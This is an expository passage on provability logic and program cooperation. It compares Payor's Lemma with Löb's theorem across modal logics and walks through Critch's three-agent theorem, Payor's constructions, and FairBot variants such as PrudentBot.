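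This comparison needs the added axiom. Without it, K proves □x→x only when it also proves x, so Löb's theorem is true of K but has no use. Cooperation always involves additional axioms, because the players' rules are facts about their particular actions and don't follow from logic alone.

The lemma requires less logic than Löb's theorem but a stronger hypothesis. Lines 1 to 4 of its proof derive □x→x, the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, from □(□x→x)→x. The reverse derivation is not possible in K. In the single-world model with x false, □x→x is true, but □(□x→x)→x is false because the neighbours are provably reliable and still do not pay. Löb's theorem requires that the neighbours pay if they can prove that they all will, while the lemma requires that they pay if they can prove their own reliability, which is weaker evidence.

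### Trust and belief in GL

The difference between the two hypotheses disappears in GL. Line 2 of the proof, □x→□(□x→x), shows that belief implies trust, and K already proves it. GL's special principle, □(□x→x)→□x, is the converse. Together they give

□x↔□(□x→x).

In GL, then, a sentence is provable exactly when its reliability is provable. Replacing □(□x→x) with □x in the lemma's hypothesis gives □x→x, the hypothesis of Löb's theorem. For programs that reason in PA, the lemma therefore applies to exactly the same sentences as Löb's theorem. It gives them a proof of cooperation that is shorter and easier to understand, but any outcome it establishes also follows from Löb's theorem.

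Demski discusses this relation in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (November 2025). He notes that people usually read Löb's theorem as the negative result that one can trust a belief only in the trivial case where one already holds it. This is strange for beliefs in general. Someone who thinks that rain tomorrow is very unlikely, and that their own forecast is very probably accurate, trusts their belief about rain without believing that it will rain. Löb's theorem rules out such a state, whereas Payor's Lemma holds even in logics that allow trust without belief.

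Demski also points out that both results work in the other direction:

- **Two-way Löb**: ⊢ □x→x if and only if ⊢ x.
- **Two-way Payor**: ⊢ □(□x→x)→x if and only if ⊢ x.

The added directions are easy to prove, because a system that proves x also proves "if y, then x" for any y. But they show that the system can prove neither hypothesis unless it can also prove x. If a group adds the right conditional to what it knows about itself, it cannot leave open whether the outcome will happen.

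The hypotheses are still useful because agents can make them true by choosing how to act. According to Demski, agents can apply Löb's theorem by arranging for belief in a good outcome to bring it about, and Payor's Lemma by arranging for trust in a good outcome to do so. Each neighbour controls only one payment and cannot make x true alone, but can adopt a rule for when to pay. Several such rules may together imply the hypothesis.

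### The hypothesis must be provable

The lemma requires its hypothesis to be provable in PA, not just true. For example, let x be the contradiction ⊥. The hypothesis is then □(□⊥→⊥)→⊥. Since □⊥→⊥ means that PA is consistent, the hypothesis means that PA does not prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, this is true if PA is consistent, even though ⊥ is false. This does not contradict the lemma, because a consistent PA cannot prove the hypothesis. If it could, the lemma would give a proof of ⊥.

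The same choice of x, ⊥, shows how much weaker the lemma is logically than Löb's theorem. As Levine notes, Löb's theorem then becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if PA proves its own consistency, it proves a contradiction. Payor's Lemma shows only that if PA proves that it does *not* prove its own consistency, it proves a contradiction.

If we only assume the hypothesis, without proving it, the proof stops at line 5. Line 4 would then depend on an assumption, and necessitation does not apply to such lines. If it did, one could derive P→□P for any sentence P, as a commenter on the forum post *Löb's Lemma* points out.

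Programs can meet this requirement easily, because PA can prove what their code implies. Ana, Ben and Carla have no code to show one another. Perhaps all three would pay if they could establish that they are reliable. But if none of them can establish that conditional about the group, the lemma does not apply, and they may all stay at home and keep their money.

We can work out exactly how much they have to establish. Let H stand for the hypothesis □(□x→x)→x. K proves the following:

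(H∧□H)→x.

By line 2 of the table, □x implies □(□x→x), and if H is true, □(□x→x) implies x. So K proves H→(□x→x). By necessitation and distributivity, K also proves □H→□(□x→x). So if □H is true, the group has trust, and if H is also true, that trust leads to x.

H therefore only needs to be true and believed by the group. The group does not need to believe that it believes H. The two requirements match the two steps of the Kripke proof, which uses the hypothesis once at u and once at v. Proving H inside the system satisfies both, because ⊢ H gives ⊢ □H by necessitation.

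The iteration principle comes in only when we want to conclude that the group believes x, as opposed to concluding that x is true. Demski writes each of the two results as a single formula as well as a rule. For Löb's theorem the formula is GL's special principle, and for the lemma it is

□(□(□x→x)→x)→□x,

or □H→□x for short. K does not prove this formula. Take three worlds with arrows only from w1 to w2 and from w2 to w3, and let x be false at all of them. No world is visible from w3, so □x is true there and □x→x is false. Hence □(□x→x) is false at w2, which makes H true at w2. Since only w2 is visible from w1, □H is true at w1, but □x is false there.

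K4 does prove the formula. As shown above, □H gives □(□x→x), and the iteration principle then gives □□(□x→x). From this and □H, distributivity gives □x. PA satisfies the iteration principle, so the distinction makes no difference to programs that search for proofs in PA. It could matter for agents who do not always know what they believe.

### Logics in which trust is automatic

The lemma is informative only if H is weaker than x, so that the proof derives something stronger than the condition it starts from. In some logics, H and x are already equivalent.

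The simplest example is T, a basic logic of knowledge that consists of K plus the axiom □x→x for every x. Necessitation gives □(□x→x), so trust is a theorem for every x. Since H is a conditional whose "if" part is this theorem, H is equivalent to its "then" part, x, and the lemma reduces to "if ⊢ x, then ⊢ x".

One might expect belief to be different, because beliefs can be false. The standard logic of belief, KD45, does not have □x→x as a theorem. It adds three principles to K:

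- **D**: beliefs are consistent, ¬□⊥.
- **4**: an agent who believes x also believes that they believe it, □x→□□x.
- **5**: an agent who does not believe x believes that they do not, ¬□x→□¬□x.

Yet KD45 also proves □(□x→x) for every x. If the agent believes x, line 2 of the lemma's proof gives □(□x→x). If the agent does not believe x, principle 5 gives □¬□x. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so ¬□x implies □x→x, and the agent believes □x→x in this case too. The agent therefore has trust in both cases, and H is again equivalent to x. The derivation uses principle 5 but neither D nor 4.

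Suppose the neighbours' beliefs satisfy KD45 and they do not believe that they will all pay. They are aware that they lack this belief, so they believe the conditional "if we believe we will all pay, then we will all pay", simply because they think its "if" part is false. This counts as trusting themselves, so under the rule "pay if we trust ourselves" they all pay. Their rule therefore amounts to paying unconditionally, although it appears to set a condition.

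The same thing cannot happen in PA. If PA proved ¬□x for some x, it would prove its own consistency, since an inconsistent system proves everything. By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot do this if it is consistent, so it never proves that a sentence is unprovable in PA. A program that relies on PA therefore cannot acquire trust by proving that x is unprovable.

Trust is automatic in every model on a frame exactly when each world that is visible from some world has an arrow to itself. In T, every world has such an arrow. In KD45, any two worlds visible from the same world are visible from each other. The two can be the same world, so each visible world has an arrow to itself. In GL, no world has an arrow to itself, while K and K4 allow such arrows but do not require them.

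In the following table, "Löb's theorem" means the step from an added axiom □x→x to x.

| Logic | Is trust automatic? | Payor's Lemma | Löb's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | no | informative | fails |
| K4 | no | informative | fails |
| GL | no, it is equivalent to belief | informative | holds |
| T | yes | empty | fails |
| KD45 | yes | empty | fails |

Löb's theorem fails in T and KD45 because both logics allow a model whose only world is accessible from itself. Payor's Lemma holds in all five logics, but it is trivial in T and KD45. Of the principles that KD45 adds to K, only principle 5 makes the lemma trivial. The lemma is therefore still informative for an agent who has consistent beliefs and always knows what they believe, provided that they do not always know what they *don't* believe.

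## How does a group use the lemma to cooperate?

Payor's Lemma is about a single sentence x, but each member of a group controls only one action. To apply the lemma to a group, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives every member a rule and shows that the rules together imply the lemma's hypothesis. Critch states the theorem for three agents and credits the agent-foundations researcher Scott Garrabrant with inspiring it.

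Let A, B and C be the sentences "Ana pays", "Ben pays" and "Carla pays", and let E be A∧B∧C, "everyone pays". Suppose that each neighbour acts through a program that can read the other two programs. Each program has its own proof system, which contains PA and may have extra axioms. Write □₁ for "Ana's system proves", □₂ for "Ben's system proves" and □₃ for "Carla's system proves". A joint box, □ₑ, means that all three systems prove a sentence:

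□ₑy stands for □₁y∧□₂y∧□₃y.

**Critch's theorem.** Suppose that PA proves these three conditionals:

- □₁(□ₑE→E)→A
- □₂(□ₑE→E)→B
- □₃(□ₑE→E)→C

Then ⊢ E.

The sentence □ₑE→E means that the group is reliable: if all three systems prove that everyone pays, then everyone pays. Ana, Ben and Carla each pay if their own system proves that everyone pays. These conditionals don't specify what the neighbours do if they find no proof, so someone who always pays also satisfies them.

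To prove the theorem, suppose that all three systems prove □ₑE→E. Then Ana, Ben and Carla all pay, by their three rules. PA can follow this reasoning, so

⊢ □ₑ(□ₑE→E)→E.

This is the hypothesis of Payor's Lemma, with E as x and the joint box as □. The lemma gives ⊢ E provided that the joint box obeys necessitation and distributivity, which it does. Necessitation holds because all three systems prove whatever PA proves, and PA can verify that they do. Distributivity holds because if all three systems prove both y→z and y, all three prove z.

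A larger group can use the same argument with more rules. For the thousand people who want to drain Hume's meadow, the first step combines a thousand conditionals instead of three, and the lemma then applies in the same way. Each person must be able to establish what rule every other person follows, but does not have to estimate how likely the others are to help.

### What Ana checks

Ana's program looks for a proof of □ₑE→E. It can find one as follows.

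1. Assume that all three systems prove E.
2. Ben's system then proves E, so it also proves "if □ₑE, then E", because a conditional follows from its "then" part.
3. That is the proof Ben's rule asks for, so Ben pays.
4. The same reasoning applies to Carla and to Ana herself, so everyone pays.
5. Dropping the assumption, Ana concludes that if all three systems prove E, then E is true.

Ana has proved that the group is reliable, so by her rule she pays. Her proof used only PA and the three rules, so Ben's and Carla's programs can find it too, and they pay as well.

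Critch describes the group's check as one that "nests inside itself". The sentence Ana is checking is partly about whether she pays, which depends on the result of this same check. It is also about Ben and Carla, who are checking the same sentence. Under the assumption in step 1, Ana's program can work out what all three checks would return without running any of them, which avoids an endless regress.

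### Three proof systems as one

The lemma requires only that the joint box obey necessitation and distributivity, so the box need not describe a proof system that anyone uses. But if each neighbour adds finitely many axioms to PA, the joint box does correspond to a single system. Let α, β and γ be the conjunctions of the axioms that Ana, Ben and Carla add, respectively. Ana's system proves y exactly when PA proves α→y, and likewise for the other two. All three systems therefore prove y exactly when PA proves (α∨β∨γ)→y, so the joint system is PA with the one extra axiom α∨β∨γ.

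For example, suppose Ana and Carla each add the axiom that PA is consistent, ¬□⊥, while Ben adds the false axiom □⊥. The joint axiom is then equivalent to "¬□⊥ or □⊥", a tautology, so the joint system is PA. The theorem still applies even though Ben's system contradicts the other two.

A commenter on the post showed how to extend this to systems with infinitely many extra axioms. For every choice of three finite sets of axioms, one from each system, the joint system has an axiom stating that at least one of the sets contains only true axioms. Another commenter objected that a proof could then mix axioms from different systems, but withdrew the objection. α does not follow from "α or β or γ", so any conclusion has to follow from each system's axioms separately.

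### The proof in words

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch calls a reliable group "trustworthy". He notes that this property is not trivial, since a formal verifier can have bugs and a group of people can fail to understand itself. The table below puts his sentences beside the formulas for the three neighbours. Lines 1 to 4 are what the theorem adds to the lemma.

| Line | PA proves | In words |
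|---|---|---|
| 1 | □₁(□ₑE→E)→A | If Ana verifies that the group is trustworthy, she cooperates. |
| 2 | □₂(□ₑE→E)→B | If Ben verifies it, he cooperates. |
| 3 | □₃(□ₑE→E)→C | If Carla verifies it, she cooperates. |
| 4 | □ₑ(□ₑE→E)→E | The group will cooperate on the basis of verified trustworthiness. |
| 5 | E→(□ₑE→E) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. |
| 6 | □ₑE→□ₑ(□ₑE→E) | If the group verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. |
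| 7 | □ₑE→E | The group is trustworthy. |
| 8 | □ₑ(□ₑE→E) | The group is verifiably trustworthy. |
| 9 | E | The group cooperates. |

Readers may find line 7 hard to follow in symbols. Critch summarizes it by saying that verified cooperation is a stronger condition than verified trustworthiness, so a group that acts on verified trustworthiness will also act on verified cooperation.

"The group verifies" means here that every member does so separately. The neighbours do not pool their reasoning, and nobody announces a result.

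### Looking for a proof about the others

Critch also considers a more obvious strategy, in which each agent looks for a proof that the others cooperate:

- □₁(B∧C)→A
- □₂(A∧C)→B
- □₃(A∧B)→C

These rules also lead to E, but Critch says the proof involves much more nesting, with A thinking about what B thinks about what C thinks, and so on. To show that Ben pays, Ana has to show that Ben can prove that she and Carla pay. Whether he can depends on what Ana and Carla can prove. Each neighbour has two others to consider, so the number of lines of thought doubles at each level, from two at the first to 1,024 at the tenth.

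The three rules do not guarantee that anyone pays. In the model with a single world that sees itself, we can delete the boxes, and the rules become B∧C→A, A∧C→B and A∧B→C, which are all true if nobody pays. Critch's rules exclude this outcome because □ₑE→E reduces to the tautology E→E, so each neighbour pays.

Löb's theorem can end the regress, and using the joint box □ₑ keeps the proof short. If all three systems prove E, then Ana's system proves B∧C, Ben's proves A∧C and Carla's proves A∧B, so everyone pays. Hence ⊢ □ₑE→E, and Löb's theorem for the joint system gives E. But this argument again needs the auxiliary sentence ψ.

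Critch estimates that the lemma cuts the proof to a third of its length, counting about six lines of logic against about 18. The six lines match the proof of the lemma alone. If we also count the neighbours' rules, the proof in the table above takes nine lines. Counted the same way, the obvious strategy takes 17: three for the rules, two to reach □ₑE→E, and the 12 other lines in the earlier proof of Löb's theorem. The lemma then saves closer to half the lines than two thirds.

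Such a count measures how much a reader has to follow when starting from necessitation, distributivity and the iteration principle. It understates the difference for someone starting from arithmetic, because it leaves out the construction of ψ and the proof of the iteration principle, both of which the longer proof needs. But a reader who already accepts Löb's theorem can cite it in one line, which gives the obvious strategy the shorter proof. The count also does not measure how long a program would have to search, since a proof written out in PA is far longer than its outline in modal logic.

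### Payor's five constructions

*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) gives five sets of rules that lead to cooperation. Payor wants agents to cooperate because they see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it, and he thinks proofs by Löb's theorem model this poorly. He calls an action *legible* if others can prove that the agent will take it. The rules below use one box because all the agents share a proof system. The first three sets involve only Ana and Ben.

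**Construction 1.** Ana pays exactly when she can prove that if she pays, Ben pays. Ben pays if he can prove that Ana pays.

A↔□(A→B) and □A→B

This works because Ana pays only for a reason that is provable whenever it holds. If A holds, so does □(A→B), and by the iteration principle □(A→B) is itself provable. Since □(A→B) provably makes Ana pay, □A follows. So PA proves A→□A, and Ben's rule then gives A→B. Because A→B is provable, Ana pays, and because her payment is now provable, Ben pays too.

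Payor sees it as a flaw that this argument needs the "only when" half of Ana's rule. If she might also pay on a whim, then A no longer guarantees □A, and the argument cannot show that Ben pays whenever she does. Payor thinks it should not matter that Ana *could* act for an illegible reason if her actual reason is legible. For programs that reason in PA, the flaw affects only this argument. Ana's weaker rule still gives □(A∧B)→(A∧B), so cooperation follows by Löb's theorem.

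**Construction 2.** Ana now checks whether her *provable* payment would make Ben pay.

□(□A→B)→A and □A→B

The sentence Ana needs to prove, □A→B, is Ben's rule. She can read it in his code, so she pays. Her payment is then provable, so Ben pays. Payor calls this the cleanest construction he knows for two agents, although he would prefer a condition that referred to its own activation instead of to A.

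Replacing A with □A also avoids an oddity of the first construction. In the comments on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Payor describes A→B as a "poor man's counterfactual", a stand-in for "if Ana paid, so would Ben". It is a bad one when Ana does not pay, because A→B is then true whatever Ben would have done. Payor wants Ana to treat her choice as determining Ben's beliefs about her, and □A→B describes how Ben responds to such a belief.

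**Construction 3.** Ana hands the decision to a separate mechanism X, and pays if X provably activates.

□X→A, □A→B and X↔□(X→B)

X activates exactly when it is provable that its activation would make Ben pay. As in the first construction, X implies □X, so if X activates, Ana provably pays, which makes Ben pay. PA therefore proves X→B, X activates, and both pay. Payor says that the rule X↔□(□X→B) would also work. The advantage is that Ana has to reveal only a mechanism that can compel her to pay, and Ben can inspect X without understanding the rest of her program.

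**Construction 4.** For three agents, everyone applies Ana's rule from the second construction to the rest of the group.

- □(□A→B∧C)→A
- □(□B→A∧C)→B
- □(□C→A∧B)→C

Payor proves cooperation by removing one person at a time. Suppose Carla provably pays. Then Ana and Ben need to consider only each other, and they cooperate as a group of two. So if Carla provably pays, Ana and Ben pay. Carla's rule is to look for this sentence, so she pays, and so do Ana and Ben. The same method extends to groups of four, five, and so on. Payor admits that the argument is not the easiest to follow.

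This construction needs more logic than Critch's theorem. Reducing the group to two inside the assumption □C requires the iteration principle, □C→□□C, and K alone is not enough. A model with three worlds in a ring, where each world has access only to the next, shows why. Ana alone fails to pay at the first world, Ben alone at the second and Carla alone at the third, yet all three rules are true at every world. For example, □A is true at the second world because Ana pays at the third, but B∧C is false at the second. Ana's condition therefore fails at the first world, and her rule does not require her to pay there. Critch's theorem excludes this model because the members in that theorem all check the same sentence about the whole group.

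**Construction 5.** The group agrees on one mechanism or leader, X, and everyone pays if X provably activates.

□X→A, □X→B, □X→C and X↔□(□X→A∧B∧C)

The sentence X must prove follows immediately from the three members' rules, so X activates, its activation is provable, and everybody pays. Payor finds this the cleanest way to handle a group because only X has to reason about the group as a whole.

The proofs for the second and fifth constructions use necessitation and ordinary propositional steps, but neither distributivity nor the iteration principle. The second construction works because Ben is willing to act on a bare proof, and the fifth because all three members are. The condition that Ana or X has to check then just restates what those agents' code does.

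While writing *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, Payor noticed that his constructions were closer to Löb's theorem than he had hoped. He ends the post by proving Löb's theorem with the mechanism from the third construction. Suppose that ⊢ □x→x, and let X↔□(X→x). If X is true, then □X is true, as before. Since □(X→x) is also true, □x follows, and then x. So ⊢ X→x, which makes X true, and therefore x.

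The resemblance is exact. In the earlier proof of Löb's theorem, ψ is equivalent to □ψ→x. By necessitation and distributivity, □ψ is equivalent to □(□ψ→x), which is the condition on X with □ψ in place of X. The mechanism is therefore the provability of ψ, but its role is different. A logician constructs the sentence ψ to complete a proof, while Ana builds the device X and shows it to Ben. In a later note, Payor writes that he thinks his constructions are better founded than an approach based on Löb's theorem, but that he cannot yet explain why.

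### Legible groups of people

Payor notes that a central mechanism simplifies the reasoning but invites manipulation if nobody reliably checks it. So he doesn't clearly prefer it to the fourth construction, in which all members do their own checking. He adds that people can share the work of checking. If Ana has good reason to trust Ben's judgement of the group, she can use it to inform her own.

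*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* combines these ideas in a sketch of what might work for real groups. The group entrusts the choice to one or a few leaders whom members can understand and have reason to trust. Members also try to build trust with one another so that they can help each other judge whether the group is trustworthy. Anyone who finds that some members cannot understand the leaders or carry out the checks should tell the whole group. If the group cannot establish that it is trustworthy, it may have to dissolve and reorganise into structures that can.

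Payor adds the maxim that "yes requires the possibility of no". By this maxim, if nobody at a meeting feels able to voice doubts about the bridge, the neighbours have little reason to rely on the meeting's unanimous agreement. This advice is Payor's reflection on the formulas, and the theorems do not establish it. People cannot read one another's rules as programs can, so any trust the group achieves will fall short of proof.

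### What the agents need in advance

The neighbours need no messages on the evening they decide, but Critch's theorem does require them to share several things beforehand.

**The code must be readable.** PA must be able to prove all three rules, including those of the other members. If Ben follows the right rule but Ana cannot tell that he does, she cannot carry out step 3 of her check. The programs can have different texts, so the theorem avoids CliqueBot's main weakness. Each program must also be able to refer to its own code, because E includes that program's own action. Howard's self-quoting program shows how to do this.

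The members' proof systems may differ, as with two FairBots, if they have enough in common to reproduce the proof. Critch ensures this by requiring each system to contain PA. The members also need to know which systems the others use, because the joint box refers to all of them. Differences in strength do not prevent cooperation, though they can expose a member with a stronger system to a defector.

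All three rules must contain the same sentence E, which fixes both what counts as cooperating and who belongs to the group. Suppose Ana thinks a fourth neighbour, Dan, is part of the plan, but Dan never pays. If all the proof systems are PA and each neighbour pays only when the check succeeds, Ana does not find her proof, because if she did, PA would also prove that Dan pays, by Löb's theorem. Ben and Carla, whose E covers only the original three, do not find theirs either, because Ana does not pay. So nobody pays, although Ana, Ben and Carla would all have paid if Ana's E had also covered only the three of them.

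Demski makes the same point in *Comparing Payor & Löb*. He describes Critch's rule as a fixed strategy for a known game because it presupposes a definition of cooperation. A commenter there compares the lemma to an assurance contract. Signing such a contract is an easier decision than donating unconditionally, and the lemma shows that if everyone signs, the project is funded. Critch's rules replace the person who would hold the neighbours' money, but someone still has to write the contract, and everyone has to sign the same one.

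## Is the Payor-style agent a new agent?

In a match between two players, each controls exactly half of the outcome, and a rule for cooperating need not mention the joint outcome E at all. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* already contains such a rule as a one-way conditional: in Payor's second construction, Ana cooperates if she can prove that her provable cooperation would lead Ben to cooperate. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, which a LessWrong user called transhumanist atom understander posted in March 2026, makes the rule into a complete definition of a program. With P for "Ana cooperates" and Q for "Ben cooperates", the definition is

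P↔□(□P→Q).

We can call a program with this rule a *Payor-style FairBot*. The original FairBot, whose rule is P↔□Q, looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates. The Payor-style program only needs a proof that, if its own cooperation is provable, the opponent cooperates.

This condition is based on Payor's idea of breaking the regress by assuming that the opponent's check of □P succeeds. In the comments, he defends the assumption by arguing that whether P is provable is up to the player. In his earlier comments on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, he called it a rather aggressive way to cut the loop, because it applies in every context, and thought a weaker assumption might allow more cooperation.

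### The real match and two simulations

To show that the Payor-style FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, suppose that it defects in the real match, at a world w0. By its rule, □(□P→Q) is then false at w0, so □P→Q is false at some world w1 visible from w0. Then □P is true and Q is false at w1. But CooperateBot provably cooperates, so Q is true at every world visible from w0, including w1. This is a contradiction, so the Payor-style FairBot cooperates.

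If Ben's program is also a Payor-style FairBot, its rule is Q↔□(□Q→P), and the proof goes one world further.

| World | What it represents | What has to be true there |
|---|---|---|
| w0 | the real match | P is false, by assumption |
| w1 | Ana's simulation of Ben | □P is true and Q is false, by Ana's rule at w0 |
| w2 | the simulated Ben's simulation of Ana | □Q is true and P is false, by Ben's rule at w1 |

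Since □P is true at w1, P must be true at w2, which contradicts the last row. So Ana cooperates, and Ben does too, by the same argument with the roles exchanged. The proof uses only arrows from one world to the next, so it is valid in K.

The March post raises a concern about w1. Simulating Ben on the assumption that Ana provably cooperates looks like running him against CooperateBot, and Ana has no reason to care how Ben treats CooperateBot. Payor replied that the assumed proof covers only the match between Ana and Ben. The simulated Ben can still read Ana's full program and find out how she would treat anyone else.

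PrudentBot shows that he is right. It exploits CooperateBot, so if w1 were a match against CooperateBot, Ana would expect PrudentBot to defect and would defect herself. But PrudentBot also checks how Ana's program acts towards DefectBot, and the assumption □P does not affect that. Ana's program passes the check, so PrudentBot cooperates at w1, and therefore Ana cooperates with it in the real match.

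### Does depth measure the difference?

The March post counts two worlds for this proof and four for the original FairBot, but the count of four depends on putting the auxiliary sentence ψ among the premises at w0. The gap that makes the Payor-style program look like a different and simpler reasoner therefore depends on that choice.

The original FairBot also has a proof two worlds deep, if we directly use GL's ban on endless chains of arrows. Let the rules be P↔□Q and Q↔□P, and suppose P is false at w0.

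1. By Ana's rule, Q is false at some world visible from w0. Because chains of arrows come to an end, we can choose w1 to be a last such world, so that Q is false at w1 but true at every world visible from it.
2. By Ben's rule, □P is false at w1, so P is false at some world w2 visible from w1.
3. Every world visible from w2 is also visible from w1, so Q is true at all of them. That makes □Q true at w2, and Ana's rule then makes P true there, which is a contradiction.

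The two programs therefore differ in how Ana gets to w1, since depth alone does not distinguish them. The Payor-style proof works with any world where Ben betrays her expectations, and she can picture such a world as a simulation of him. The proof for the original FairBot needs a *last* world where Ben defects, and Ana cannot infer from her picture of Ben that there is one.

### The correction

*My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot* appeared as a follow-up post in July 2026. The March post's author also states the result in that post's comments: PA proves that a program satisfies one definition if and only if PA proves that it satisfies the other. The author says that the proof of this equivalence requires Löb's theorem. Proving the two directions separately shows that only one of them does.

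**From the Payor-style rule to the original.** Suppose that P↔□(□P→Q) is a theorem.

1. Q implies □P→Q, so □Q implies □(□P→Q), which implies P. Hence □Q→P.
2. Now suppose P. Then □(□P→Q) is true, and by the iteration principle it is also provable. Since it provably implies P, we get □P.
3. The iteration principle turns □P into □□P. From this and □(□P→Q), distributivity gives □Q. Hence P→□Q.

Together these give P↔□Q, and the derivation stays within K4.

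**From the original rule to the Payor-style one.** Suppose that P↔□Q is a theorem.

1. If P is true, so is □Q, and therefore □(□P→Q).
2. Conversely, suppose □(□P→Q). The iteration principle gives □Q→□□Q, and because □Q provably implies P, □□Q implies □P. So □Q→□P is a theorem. Combining it with the supposition gives □(□Q→Q).
3. GL's special principle turns □(□Q→Q) into □Q, and P follows.

K4 cannot replace GL in the last step. In the model with a single reflexive world, let P and Q both be false. The original rule P↔□Q is true there. But □(□P→Q) reduces to P→Q, which is true, so a Payor-style FairBot would have to cooperate.

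For programs that reason in PA, then, the Payor-style agent is not a new agent. Its rule and FairBot's are equivalent whatever the opponent, and PA proves that they are. No modal agent can treat the two programs differently, although an opponent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text would. Payor's 2023 claim that his program would cooperate with FairBot-like programs as well as with its own kind also follows from this equivalence.

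Ana's rule in Payor's first construction, P↔□(P→Q), is also FairBot. K4 proves P→□P from this rule, as the previous section showed, and so P→□Q. The converse, □Q→P, follows as in step 1 above. In the other direction, starting from P↔□Q, □(P→Q) is equivalent to □(□Q→Q), which is equivalent to □Q by GL's principle, and so to P.

In the comments, Payor suspects that □P→Q may be "a bit of a hack" compared with P→Q, which more directly expresses what would happen if the player cooperated. The March post favors □P→Q because opponents in these games respond to what they can prove about an action, not to the action itself. In PA, a player does the same thing under either formula.

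In K, the choice between the two versions does matter. Take two worlds, each accessible only from the other, with Ana alone cooperating at the first and Ben alone at the second. The rules P↔□(P→Q) and Q↔□(Q→P) hold at both worlds, but Ana and Ben never both cooperate. The version with □P rules out this model, which is an advantage for agents whose reasoning is weaker than PA's.

### Fairness as a response to betrayal

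The August 2026 post *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* puts Payor's condition into ordinary language, using "knows" for "has a proof" and "possible" for "not provably false". In symbols, "y is possible" is ◇y, which means ¬□¬y. ◇y is true at a world if y is true at some world visible from that world.

Under the original definition, a fair player defects exactly when it is possible that the opponent defects. Only Löb's theorem rules out the case where two fair players both defect because the other might.

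The new definition starts from betrayal. Ben *betrays* Ana if he defects although there is a proof that she cooperates. A fair player defects exactly when it is possible that the opponent betrays them:

¬P↔◇(□P∧¬Q).

This is the Payor-style rule with both sides negated. The proof that two fair players cooperate takes two steps:

1. A fair player never betrays anyone. Suppose Ana is fair and knows that Ben cooperates. He cannot betray her without defecting, so a betrayal is impossible, and she cooperates. In symbols, □Q→P.
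2. Suppose Ben is fair and Ana knows it. By the first step, with the roles exchanged, she knows that he never betrays her. So she cooperates.

It is enough for Ana to know that Ben would not defect against someone who provably cooperates. She doesn't need to predict that he will cooperate. CooperateBot would not defect against a provable cooperator, and neither would the original FairBot, which cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other agent cooperates.

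A reader of the post suggested treating betrayal as the opponent's choice, to which the fair player then reacts. The reply was that Ben betrays Ana only if he defects and there is a proof that she cooperates. Ana controls whether there is such a proof, so she decides whether Ben has the opportunity to betray her.

The same reply retells the proof as a story about successive days, in which □y means "y was true yesterday". Suppose Ana defects today. Then Ben betrayed her yesterday, which means he defected although she had cooperated the day before. But Ben is also fair, so he defected only because Ana had betrayed him on that earlier day by defecting. She cannot have both cooperated and defected that day.

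On this reading, the original FairBot plays Tit-for-Tat, copying what its opponent did the day before. Two such players cooperate if there was a first day, since every boxed sentence is true on that day. If the past has no beginning, they may always have defected against each other. The argument about betrayal relies only on the previous two days and does not require a first day.

We can also see from the days why the derivation of P→□Q needed the iteration principle. If Ben defects every day, a Payor-style Ana defects on the second and third days. She cooperates on the fourth because she defected on the second, so Ben's defection on the third doesn't count as a betrayal. A Tit-for-Tat player would defect on the fourth day. If □y instead means that y was true on *every* earlier day, the iteration principle holds. Ana then defects from the second day onwards, and so does the original FairBot,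 which now behaves like Trigger.

### Is there only one FairBot?

Different starting points have repeatedly led to the same program. *Is there only one FairBot?*, also from August 2026, notes that Slepnev, whom Barasz and colleagues credit with the idea of FairBot, once published yet another formula, and that it is equivalent to theirs. The post asks whether FairBot might be the only *rank-zero* modal agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. An agent is rank-zero if its rule refers only to the opponent's action in the current match. PrudentBot is not rank-zero, because its rule also refers to the opponent's action against DefectBot.

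A reply, which its writer worked out with the AI model Claude, answers yes for rules without nested boxes. This case is small enough to check by hand because such a rule can distinguish only four situations: PA proves that the opponent cooperates, proves that it defects, proves neither, or proves both and is inconsistent. An unexploitable agent has to defect in the second situation, and also in the third, because an opponent whose action is unprovable may be defecting. The agent can cooperate or defect in each of the other two, which leaves four possible rules.

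| The agent cooperates exactly when | Formula | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| never | ⊥ | defects |
| PA is inconsistent | □⊥ | defects |
| PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and PA is consistent | □Q∧¬□⊥ | defects |
| PA proves that the opponent cooperates | □Q | cooperates |

The third agent fails because cooperating with its copy would require a proof in PA that the copy cooperates. The copy cooperates only if PA is consistent, so PA would also prove its own consistency.

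With nested boxes the answer changes. The reply gives the counterexample

P↔□□Q.

This agent, which we can call X, cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates (□□Q). Two copies of X cooperate by Löb's theorem, since a proof that both cooperate would also yield a proof that this is provable. If PA is sound, X is unexploitable, because we can infer □Q from □□Q, and then Q from □Q. But □□Q and □Q are not equivalent in GL. If v is the only world accessible from w, no world is accessible from v, and Q is false at v, then □Q is false at w, but □□Q is true at w because □Q is vacuously true at v.

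If PA is sound, it proves □Q exactly when it proves Q, so X and FairBot never disagree about a given sentence Q. They differ in what others can prove about them, which affects how PrudentBot treats them. FairBot passes PrudentBot's test in PA+1 because it cooperates with DefectBot only if □⊥ is true. X cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □□⊥ is true. To rule that out, PA+1 would have to prove that PA does not prove □⊥, which amounts to proving its own consistency. PA+1 cannot do this, by Gödel's second theorem, so PrudentBot defects against X. X also defects, so each gets 2, whereas FairBot and PrudentBot would cooperate and get 3 each.

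The reply lists further counterexamples: rules with three or more boxes in front of Q, and a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1. Infinitely many agents therefore meet the original conditions, and transhumanist atom understander, who had posed the question, suggested sorting them by how deeply their boxes are nested.

The same follow-up comment suggests that X fails with PrudentBot because PA+1 cannot prove that X is unexploitable, although it is. PA+1 cannot even prove that X defects against DefectBot. Trying to restore uniqueness by requiring that PA+1 prove the agent unexploitable against every opponent would rule out FairBot itself. Against an opponent that cooperates exactly when □⊥ is true, FairBot cooperates exactly when □□⊥ is true. To prove that FairBot does not cooperate while this opponent defects, PA+1 would again have to prove its own consistency.

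### What the new definition adds

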